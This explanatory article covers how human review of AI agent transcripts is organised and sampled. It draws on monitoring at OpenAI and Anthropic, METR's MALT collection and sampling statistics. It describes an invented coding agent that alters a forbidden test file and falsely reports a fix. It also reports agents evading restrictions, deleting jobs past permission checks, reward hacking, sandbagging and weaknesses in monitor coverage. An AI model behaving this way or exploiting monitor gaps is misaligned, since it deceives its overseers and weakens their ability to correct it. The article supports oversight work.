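# Dividing human review of AI reasoning traces among many reviewers

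## What is a reasoning trace, and what does reviewing one involve?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps. It runs commands, opens files or searches the web, and uses the results to choose its next step. The software around the model saves a full record of each run, called a transcript. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text the model writes for itself before or between its actions. AI companies and outside auditors read transcripts to learn what an agent did and, as far as the text allows, why.

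Reviewing traces is difficult because of their volume. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking exercises and produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. Success rates alone would have hidden a good deal. For instance, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, which reflects its safety training and is little evidence of its skill.

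No one person can read at that scale, so teams have to decide who reads what, how much of it, and how to combine the findings. Part of the work usually goes to a monitor, an automated system (often an AI model) that reads transcripts and flags some for a closer look. A reviewer is always a person. Direct research on organising reviewers dates mostly from 2025 and 2026. Older evidence comes from fields with a similar problem, such as content moderation, code review, medicine and legal document review, and how well it applies to transcripts varies.

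### What a transcript contains

Most transcripts contain instructions, the model's reasoning, its actions, and their results. In the invented run below, a coding agent works on a shop's billing program.

1. A developer tells the agent to make a failing invoice test pass and to leave the test files alone.
2. The agent writes, as reasoning, that leap years are the likely cause.
3. It runs the program's 42 tests.
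4. The results come back: 41 pass, and one fails because an invoice dated 29 February has the wrong due date.
5. The agent edits the date calculation and runs the tests again. Three now fail.
6. It writes, as reasoning, that the date in the original test looks outdated.
7. It restores the old calculation and changes the expected date in the test file.
8. It runs the tests once more, and all 42 pass.
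9. It reports to the developer that it has fixed the leap-year calculation.

Real transcripts are longer and messier. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding-agent runs with more than 63,000 steps in total, about 35 per run. Steps can also contain other steps, because an agent may hand part of its task to a second agent that has its own record. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling agent runs, describes this nesting of decisions, delegations, tool calls and responses as the main difference between agent runs and the ordinary text that people label.

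It is a mistake to skip the returned results, even though they are dull to read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a safety test called AgentHarm, whose error messages displayed a folder path containing the word "benchmark". The path revealed to the models that they were being tested, and researchers noticed only later.

### What a reviewer does

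A reviewer of the billing run starts by reconstructing the task. The second half of step 1 matters most here because it bans changing test files. Without that ban, step 7 might be ordinary maintenance. The task is often unclear from the transcript alone, so the annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding-agent failures, also had the task specification, a reference solution and access to the agent's environment.

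The reviewer next follows the actions and what each one changed. When a run has failed, the reviewer can work backwards. *CodeTracer*'s annotators began at the failing test, found the step that produced the error, and traced it back through earlier decisions until they reached one with no error before it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines the step to look for more strictly. An error is decisive if correcting that one action, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, the decisive one is the earliest. The billing run ended with every test passing, so it has no failure to work back from, and a team that opened only failed runs would never see it.

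The reviewer then compares the stated reasons with the actions. In step 6, the agent gives a reason for changing the test, but it never looked up how the shop sets due dates, so nothing in the record supports that reason. The reviewer has to work out independently whether the old date was wrong. The report in step 9 is easier to judge. The agent had already put the old calculation back, so the report is false.

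Last, the reviewer assigns a label and a severity, following written rules called a rubric. Two labels fit this run, one for changing a forbidden file and one for misreporting the result. Severity depends on the consequences, which would be minor in a practice project but serious in a system that sends real bills. The annotators for *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of 148 labelled agent transcripts, recorded the step, category and supporting evidence for each error, and rated its impact low, medium or high. Recording the step lets a second person check the judgement without reading the whole run.

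### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Reasoning text can reveal things that actions leave unclear, such as an agent's aims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded from the agents' reasoning and messages that their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

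The text is still incomplete evidence of why a model acted. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can mislead. The model may settle on an answer first and write a justification afterwards. It may need to write text to compute its answer, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or it may encode information in word choices that a normal reading would miss. No single test detects all three. A reviewer of the billing run can therefore establish that the reason in step 6 lacks support, but cannot tell whether that reason led the model to change the test.

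Newer models have made reasoning traces harder to review. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models and can do far more tasks without writing any reasoning. They also report that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than past models, though it judged the reasoning still legible. Written reasoning can also be hard to read. In one incident report, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the original reasoning.

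It also matters which text the reviewer has. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the raw trace, the summary that some providers release in its place, and the explanation shown to users. They argue that a summary can omit hesitations and reversals that a reviewer would need, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this on providers' summaries.

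Their experiments do show that a complete, readable trace can still fool its readers. In one case, a model produced an argument that stray null characters in a text would make a program write past its reserved memory. A panel of AI judges unanimously accepted the argument, even with access to the code and a reference answer. Human reviewers rejected it because every function involved stops at the same null character.

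It is sensible to base findings on actions and results where possible, and to treat the reasoning as a clue to intent. The record of actions also needs some care, because METR found small falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident.

### Four purposes of review

In their procedure, Dubois and colleagues define the purpose of a review before anyone opens a transcript. Four purposes are common, and each calls for a different way of organising the reviewers.

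Reviewers looking for rare, serious misconduct try to miss as little as possible, so they need wide coverage and a quick way to escalate what they find to a more senior or specialised colleague. Reading traces at random is nearly useless for this. The trade outlet IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding transcripts in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised a moderate alert, many of them the company's own deliberate tests. No real case reached the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

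**Estimating how common a behaviour is** requires a representative sample and one definition applied consistently. Starting from complaints would make the estimate unreliable. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 63% as failures of some kind, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. These were chats, most with a single question, so the percentages should not be applied to agents, but complaints are probably a poor starting point for agents too.

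**Checking a monitor's labels.** People label a set of transcripts, ideally without seeing the monitor's labels, and then compare their labels with the monitor's. The set must include transcripts the monitor didn't flag, because those contain everything it missed. Dubois and colleagues first looked for refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but reading by hand turned up clear refusals that used none of them. They then replaced the word search with an AI model. Checking that model's labels showed that their definition of refusal left out some agents that had abandoned the task and called it unsolvable, so they rewrote the rubric to count those cases.

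When reviewers reconstruct an incident, the transcripts depend on one another and the order of events matters. METR's inquiry had three investigators, on site for six days in all, with about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared board. A random share of this material would have given each investigator disconnected parts of many sequences of events. It makes more sense for each investigator to follow one sequence from agent to agent, even if two people then read some of the same material. METR also delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable.

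### Recall, precision and prevalence

Three measures describe how well this kind of search works. In a made-up example, a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain the behaviour it is looking for.

| | Problematic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all transcripts that contain the behaviour (here 100 of 10,000, or 1%). Recall is the share of problematic transcripts that the monitor catches (80 of 100, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are problematic (80 of 278, or about 29%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor wrongly flags (198 of 9,900, or 2%).

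Precision depends heavily on prevalence. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If only 10 of the 10,000 transcripts were problematic, the same monitor would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 200 others, so its precision would fall to roughly 4%. Reviewers would open about 26 flagged transcripts for each problematic one, even though the monitor itself had not changed.

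Recall is harder to measure because it depends on cases nobody has seen. In the table, the 20 misses are among 9,722 unflagged transcripts, so a reviewer would have to read an average of about 486 unflagged transcripts to find one.

### What close reading costs

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the human time involved. It studies agents that search the web repeatedly and then write a report. To test the paper's automatic evaluator, two annotators with master's degrees in computer science checked 20 transcripts by hand. The researchers divided each transcript into small units, on average about 155 actions and 286 claims, for a total of about 8,800 units across all the transcripts. Each annotator read the whole transcript alongside the original web pages, then entered a verdict for every unit in a spreadsheet.

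One pass over the 20 transcripts took 25 to 50 person-hours, at 10 to 20 seconds per unit. The two annotators worked independently, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83, and then resolved their disagreements. They completed three such rounds.

That is 75 minutes to two and a half hours per transcript. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 transcripts once would take 12,500 to 25,000 hours, or 7 to 14 years for someone who works 1,800 hours a year. A second reader for every transcript would double the total.

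Other reviews can take much less time, mainly because the reviewers have less to do. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* had three experts name only the decisive error in each of 184 failed runs. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, which is about 27 minutes of combined labour per run, or some 4,600 hours for 10,000 runs. (*MAADBench* (2026) reports the 27 minutes as time per annotator, but the hours only add up if that figure covers all three.) A reviewer who has a single yes-or-no question and may stop at the first clear violation could be faster still.

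*TRAIL*'s transcripts of web-research tasks averaged about 287,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the longest had 7.5 million. Its coding transcripts averaged about 617,000. According to *MAADBench*, a first annotator needed 30 to 40 minutes for each transcript, and four rounds of verification brought the total to about 115 minutes. The annotators can hardly have read every word in that time.

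Checking facts outside the transcript adds more work. The experts who looked for decisive errors sometimes had to revisit each website an agent had opened, to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Potts and Sudhof found that reviewing even one chat thoroughly could take extensive research, and was often feasible only with AI assistance. For *Failure as a Process*, labelling by hand alone would have cost too much, so an AI model drafted the labels and two people reviewed each complete run before finalizing the labels.

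## Who reads agent transcripts today, and how is the work organised?

Close reading takes 75 minutes or more per transcript, which is practical for a research sample of 20 runs. AI companies produce millions of runs, so they have a monitor read the transcripts first, and people review only what it flags. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, these reviewers examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is worrying and decide how to respond. GovAI studies the monitoring of agents that a company uses internally. This monitoring is "offline", meaning that it happens after the agent has acted and cannot stop the action. As far as GovAI is aware, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about their offline monitoring.

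### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI described its system in a March 2026 post, *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. The monitor at that time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from custom or local set-ups that the monitoring did not yet reach. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning and tool calls. Higher-severity cases went to people within 30 minutes.

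IT Brief UK reported that the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from the first five months went to members of OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. That is about seven alerts a day. Experts needed 27 minutes to find the decisive error in a failed run, and at that rate one person could review seven alerts in about three hours. Meeting the 30-minute limit takes more staff time if someone must be ready to receive a case at any hour. The company would then need 168 hours of cover a week, which is more than four full-time posts, even if most shifts pass without an alert.

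The monitor found agents that called other versions of themselves to get around a restriction, and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet. Some cases were hard to interpret. In one, an automated process repeatedly asked a model for the time. After hundreds of messages, the model began to reply with commands that would have deleted files if the process had run them. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. A reader could also interpret it as a real attempt to make the messages stop, and the transcript alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

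OpenAI justifies its confidence in the monitor partly by noting that it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. The comparison also cannot reveal cases that both the employees and the monitor missed. A model might also overlook misconduct by a copy of itself. A researcher on the project has said that OpenAI runs several monitors, including older models, over each transcript, which offers some protection against this.

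These figures end in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face break-in. They cover five months of internal coding work, so the absence of any top-severity case is weak evidence about OpenAI's agents in other settings or since then.

### Anthropic's offline monitoring

Anthropic scans a smaller share of its internal traffic and varies the share by type. The rates below come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's risk report covering February to July 2026. Of the two monitors, Claude Opus 4.6 reads only the text the agent produced, while Claude Opus 4.8 also reads what the agent received.

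| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share scanned |
|---|---|---:|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

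A monitor that reads only the output misses important context. In the billing run described earlier, the output would include the agent's change to a test file but not the developer's instruction to leave the test files alone. However, roughly half of the text from agent software passes through the fuller monitor at some point.

A second automated stage then removes false alarms, and about 50 transcripts a week reach people. The readers are researchers in AI control, which studies how to keep AI systems safe even if they are working against their developers. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, a similar number even though the two companies scan very differently. The counts are not equivalent, since many of OpenAI's alerts came from deliberate tests. Still, the size of the review queue may reflect how much people can read as well as how much the agents are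 doing wrong.

Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all agent use and that there are simple ways to disable it. It left the specifics out of the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in the system and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents that led the company to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in traffic where the monitor scanned only 0.2% of transcripts, or 1 in 500.

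In another incident from the same period, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's AI use. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents that skipped the normal permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out when they noticed the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this, and a larger review team would not have helped without one.

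Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that offline monitoring now extends to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents, and that the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Human review can also be a bottleneck. The company paused some of its higher-risk training environments, and part of them will stay closed until people can review them by hand. Reviewing environments is a different job from reading transcripts, but it probably draws on some of the same expertise.

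Besides routine monitoring, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists informal monitoring by employees during their ordinary work, checks on proposed code changes, and security monitoring. Employees who launch agents see at least some of what those agents do, and may be the first to notice something odd.

Anthropic also runs one-off searches when it finds a gap. For example, it began searching roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access after an earlier scan had missed some. Another search covered outside contractors who give feedback on model answers. For eleven months their traffic ran without the filters that block dangerous biological content, and the same setting switched off the logging of anything the filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models in that time. Anthropic ran an AI classifier over the transcripts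 it still had. Excluding deliberate tests, the classifier flagged 62, and the company found no worrying misuse in them. This search looked for misuse by people, but the work was organised in the same way, with an automated filter reducing an enormous archive to a set small enough to read in a week or two.

### Losses on the way to a reviewer

A monitor's recall does not tell an outsider how often the whole system works. For a problematic transcript to lead to a correct finding, the monitor has to scan it and flag it, the later filter has to keep it, and the reviewer has to recognise the problem. If *c* is the share of problematic transcripts scanned, *m* the share of those that the monitor flags, *k* the share of the flagged ones that the filter keeps, and *h* the share of the kept ones that the reviewer recognises, then

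overall recall = *c* × *m* × *k* × *h*.

Suppose that a company scans 25% of the relevant traffic, and that the later stages each do well, at 90%, 80% and 90%. Overall recall is then about 16%. Raising the monitor's recall from 90% to 100% would lift the total only to 18%, whereas scanning everything would lift it to 65%. (The numbers are invented, and misconduct that runs across several transcripts would have more chances of discovery.)

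Both companies test their systems with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain the kind of harm that a misaligned agent might do. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts (*m* in the formula), but not how often they survive the later filters and reach a person (*k*). GovAI asks companies to publish the share of output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. Its last recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks realistic, because none of these figures would mean much if the attacks looked unlike real ones.

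Testing the reviewers as well as the monitor seems particularly worthwhile. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms could easily dismiss a real case, and a test that ends when the monitor raises a flag would miss this.

### METR's labelled transcripts

Companies read transcripts to find misconduct, but METR needed transcripts with known answers to test the monitors it had begun using to check its own evaluations. In October 2025, it published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. MALT focuses on reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the task or its scoring in an unintended way, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs below its ability.

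METR searched its existing runs for candidates. Staff looked into unusual scores, searched for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "fast path", and used AI models to classify some transcripts. People then read every run that looked like reward hacking before METR included it. METR found no deliberate sandbagging in this search, so it instructed models to misbehave and collected 1,505 such runs. An AI model edited the reasoning to remove mentions of the instruction, and METR checked 100 runs and found no incorrect edits. Contractors read apparently harmless runs to confirm that they were harmless.

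Contractors and METR employees reviewed 2,690 transcripts, about a quarter of the collection. They confirmed 1,014 as harmless and found one of the listed behaviours in the other 1,676. Of these, 1,505 were prompted runs, and in the remaining 171 a model misbehaved unprompted.

Nobody thoroughly checked the other 8,229 transcripts. METR presumes they are harmless but, judging from the reviewed runs, expects to be wrong about roughly 6% of them. That would be around 490 transcripts, nearly three times the number of unprompted cases the search found. Many of these may involve mild behaviour such as giving up early, which METR's labels also cover. Because real cases are scarce in this collection, a 6% error rate can hide most of them. METR also warns against using MALT to estimate how common any behaviour is, because it did not randomly select the runs it reviewed.

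METR then tested monitors on the reviewed transcripts. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best ones caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, which METR's summary rounds to 80–90%. METR chose 5% because it estimated that its researchers could handle about that many false alarms during a typical evaluation. At that rate, an evaluation with 2,000 harmless runs would give them 100 false alarms to read.

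The same setting would be useless at a large company. Five percent of 20 million harmless transcripts is a million false alarms, whereas the people at OpenAI and Anthropic receive around 50 cases a week. METR says its monitors could help a team with time to read some false positives, but would need significant improvement to help one that can accept only very few. The monitors were 2025 models with a basic prompt, so newer systems may well do better. But the prompted examples were often obvious, which probably made the test easier than real use.

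Some of the monitors' mistakes would have been plain to a human reader. In one run, an agent interfered with the clock that measured its program's speed. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, with the incorrect explanation that the agent had not manipulated any timers. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR also used other methods to find a few obvious cases of reward hacking that the monitor had missed. This is a good reason to keep more than one way for transcripts to reach a human reviewer.

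METR also tested the monitors with the reasoning traces hidden. Detection of reward hacking barely changed, though few of those runs had visible reasoning. Detection of sandbagging got worse, probably because some of the signs appear only in the reasoning. Anyone outside a company who wants to look for sandbagging therefore has a strong reason to get the raw traces.

### Outside testers and embedded assessors

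Outside organisations obtain transcripts either by running models themselves or by getting access to a company's records. The UK's AI Security Institute runs models itself, as it did for the study of 6,390 hacking transcripts described earlier. In late July 2026 it ran a single cyber challenge 122 times on several models, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access switched on. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts when the report was published. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the institute's reading of how Claude Mythos 5 behaved.

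Access to company records has grown quickly in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning traces, and non-public information about how they monitored AI use. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

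Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, though Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

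The redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

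In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of the four have described their work in some detail.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo studies whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. The team will ask whether training encourages this behaviour, whether evaluations can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. The question about internal use overlaps with the work of OpenAI's coding monitor, so Apollo may be able to offer an outside view of what that monitor catches.

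Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the narrower task of assessing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will have access to raw reasoning, selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

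The terms both protect and limit Transluce's independence. Transluce takes no payment, and disagreements can go to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. But OpenAI approves the individual staff members and can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators.

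OpenAI's assessors divide the work by question, whereas a company's own reviewers mostly take cases from a queue. Apollo and Transluce may well read some of the same evaluation transcripts, but Apollo looks for signs that a model is undermining control, while Transluce judges whether the test was good. This overlap is useful because someone checking a test's quality may notice things that someone looking for misconduct would miss.

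Both pilots are short, which is their main weakness. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and names the monitoring of internal agents as one of three areas to cover first. Six weeks is long enough to inspect a set of evaluations, but too short to learn whether a monitoring team keeps up its standards over a year. Transluce and OpenAI do intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

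### What remains unpublished

Public accounts describe the monitors in much more detail than the human reviewers. Anthropic's 50 transcripts a week could take 22 hours to read at 27 minutes each, which is enough work for one part-time reader. At two and a half hours each, the time the slowest close reading took, they could take 125 hours, or about three full-time readers. The accounts don't give the actual reading time, so an outsider can't tell which estimate is closer. METR's main account of MALT identifies the reviewers as contractors and employees, but does not give their number, their hours or how often two of them agreed about the same run.

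Missed cases are harder to count, and METR's 6% figure is a rare estimate of the errors among transcripts that nobody had checked. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot assess the overall effectiveness of monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic from what the companies have published.

Companies have a reasonable motive for keeping specific weaknesses in their monitoring secret, since a capable agent that knew about them could exploit them. That motive is a much weaker reason to withhold how many people read the flagged transcripts, how long they spend on each one, or how often they disagree, because those figures would do little to help an agent avoid detection.

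## Which transcripts should people read, and what can a sample show?

How a team chooses transcripts affects what it can conclude from them. Searching for misconduct requires a different selection than estimating how common it is, and the team can calculate the limits of each before anyone starts reading.

### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

In a simple random sample, every transcript has the same chance of selection. If reviewers find a problem in 8 of 200 randomly chosen transcripts, 4% is a fair estimate for the whole collection, give or take about three percentage points. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) searched agent transcripts for flaws in the tests the agents were taking. They calculate that around 200 transcripts are enough to estimate a rate below 10% to within five points.

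A random sample can miss a small but important group. If 1% of a company's transcripts come from agents with access to sensitive servers, a random sample of 200 will include about two of those transcripts. In stratified sampling, the team divides the transcripts into groups, such as by model, task or level of access, and draws a random sample from each. It could take 50 transcripts from the agents with sensitive access and 150 from the rest.

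Risk-based selection means choosing individual transcripts that look likely to contain a problem. Reviewers can use a monitor's score, or signs suggested by Dubois and colleagues, such as tool errors, runs that nearly reached the step limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Transcripts from a model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones are also worth reading. To cover more transcripts, reviewers can read only the start and end of some, or about five turns on either side of a suspicious moment. But someone who read only the start and end of the billing run described earlier would miss the change to the test file.

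Samples meant for finding cases are best kept separate from samples meant for estimating a rate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real-world chats, keeps them separate. Its researchers first drew user messages without regard to whether they needed memory of earlier conversations. Only 40 of the 1,169 usable messages needed it, too few for detailed comparisons, so the researchers searched 11,581 unused messages and added 364 that did. They compute rates only from the original sample, where about 3% of messages needed memory. Pooling the two groups would have given 26%. They also recorded how they selected each message, so others can check the sample as well as the labels.

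### Recovering an overall rate from an uneven sample

A team that knows each transcript's chance of selection can correct for an uneven sample. It gives each transcript a weight of one divided by that chance. If reviewers read 1 in 50 flagged transcripts and 1 in 1,000 unflagged ones, each flagged transcript they read stands for 50 and each unflagged one for 1,000. With *N* transcripts in total, and a chance of selection *π* for each one,

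estimated rate = (sum of 1/*π* over the bad transcripts found) / *N*.

Weights can also be relative, with each group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security weaknesses in 31,132 add-ons for AI agents. Only 11.5% contained scripts, but the researchers made add-ons with scripts 40% of a sample for closer checking, because scripts can hide weaknesses that plain instructions cannot. Each add-on with a script got a weight of 0.115/0.40, or 0.29, and each one without got 0.885/0.60, or 1.48. If, for example, 60% of the add-ons with scripts and 10% of the others were vulnerable, the unweighted rate in the sample would be 30%, while the weighted rate would be about 16%, which is correct for the whole population.

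Weighting can make a large difference when estimating recall from a sample of transcripts. Mohl and colleagues tested AI monitors and had people check up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. One monitor, based on GPT-5.4, looked for tasks that failed to specify the form of the answer. People checked 163 of its 895 transcripts and found the flaw in 20. The monitor had flagged 14 of those 20, an apparent recall of 70%, but weighting lowered the estimate to 25%. The estimate fell because the six missed cases came from the much larger group of unflagged transcripts, so each represented many that nobody had read.

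Weighting makes the estimate unbiased, but not necessarily precise. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for recall ran from 13% to 51%, because a handful of heavily weighted transcripts determined the result. Weighting also can't correct for transcripts that had no chance of being selected. A company that randomly scans 1 in 500 transcripts can multiply its findings by 500 to estimate the total, but that estimate doesn't cover any traffic it excludes from sampling.

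### When a sample turns up nothing

Finding no bad cases puts an upper limit on how common they are. Let *p* be the share of bad transcripts in a large collection. A randomly chosen transcript is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* of them are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean sample becomes. By the usual 95% standard, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

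(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, a team that reads 300 random transcripts and finds no bad cases can say that the rate is probably below 1%. But 1% of a collection of 10 million transcripts is 100,000 bad cases. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, the team would have to read about 300,000 random transcripts and find no bad cases. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 years of full-time work for one person, and the collection could still contain 100 bad cases.

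Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a treatment is safe because a trial detected no harm, and asks how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same mathematics applies to transcripts, where the warning probably matters more because a reviewer can read a long transcript and still miss the problem. If reviewers recognise a share *h* of the bad transcripts they read, the limit rises to 3/(*hn*). Mohl and colleagues calculate that to rule out a violation rate of 5%, a perfect reader must read 59 transcripts with no violation found, while a reader who misses half of the violations must read 119.

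The formula also treats each transcript as separate evidence. Agent evaluations often repeat the same task many times, and a flaw in the task may appear in every attempt or in none. In the worst case, 300 transcripts from ten tasks provide no more evidence than ten transcripts, so the limit is about 26% instead of 1%.

A clean result for one group of agents may not hold for another. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an AI model judged 8,600 real coding sessions from two sources. It looked for behaviours including monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens checks or reviews of its work without the user's permission. The model found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public collection. In 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, the rate rounded to 0.0%, so there was at most one case. If there were none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1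 in 1,200; with one case, the limit would be about 1 in 770. Chance cannot explain so large a gap. The users and their tasks presumably differed, so a company that wants to know its own rate will have to measure it.

### What it costs to read a monitor's flags

As described earlier, a monitor's precision falls as bad cases become rarer, so reviewers must read more false alarms for each bad case they find. For example, a monitor with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% might screen a million transcripts, of which 1,000 are bad. METR's best monitors did about this well on its MALT collection.

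| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 850 | 49,950 | 50,800 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 949,050 | 949,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1.7% of the flagged transcripts, or about one in 60, are bad. Reading all the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about 8,500 hours, or nearly five years of work. Reviewers still find bad cases far faster this way than by reading at random from the whole collection, where one transcript in 1,000 is bad.

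Cutting the monitor's false positive rate from 5% to 0.1%, with the same recall, would reduce the number of flagged transcripts from 50,800 to about 1,850, nearly half of them bad, and the reading time to around 310 hours. A second automated filter, like the one Anthropic uses, can save a similar amount of time, provided it doesn't also remove many of the real cases. Improving the monitor's recall wouldn't reduce the workload, since even perfect recall would add 150 flags.

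A team that cannot read every flag could read a random sample of 1,000. That would take 167 hours and reveal about 17 bad cases. Multiplying 17 by 50.8 gives an estimate of roughly 860 bad cases among all the flags, give or take 400. The team would have a reasonable idea of the size of the problem but would have found only 2% of the bad cases. If the aim is to catch misconduct, it makes more sense to start with the highest-scoring flags and keep a smaller random sample for the estimate.

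### Checking the transcripts that nobody flagged

The monitor in the example misses 150 bad transcripts, which are scattered among 949,200 unflagged ones. An obvious check is to read a random 1,000 of these. The chance of finding none of the missed cases is

(1 − 150/949,200)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.85.

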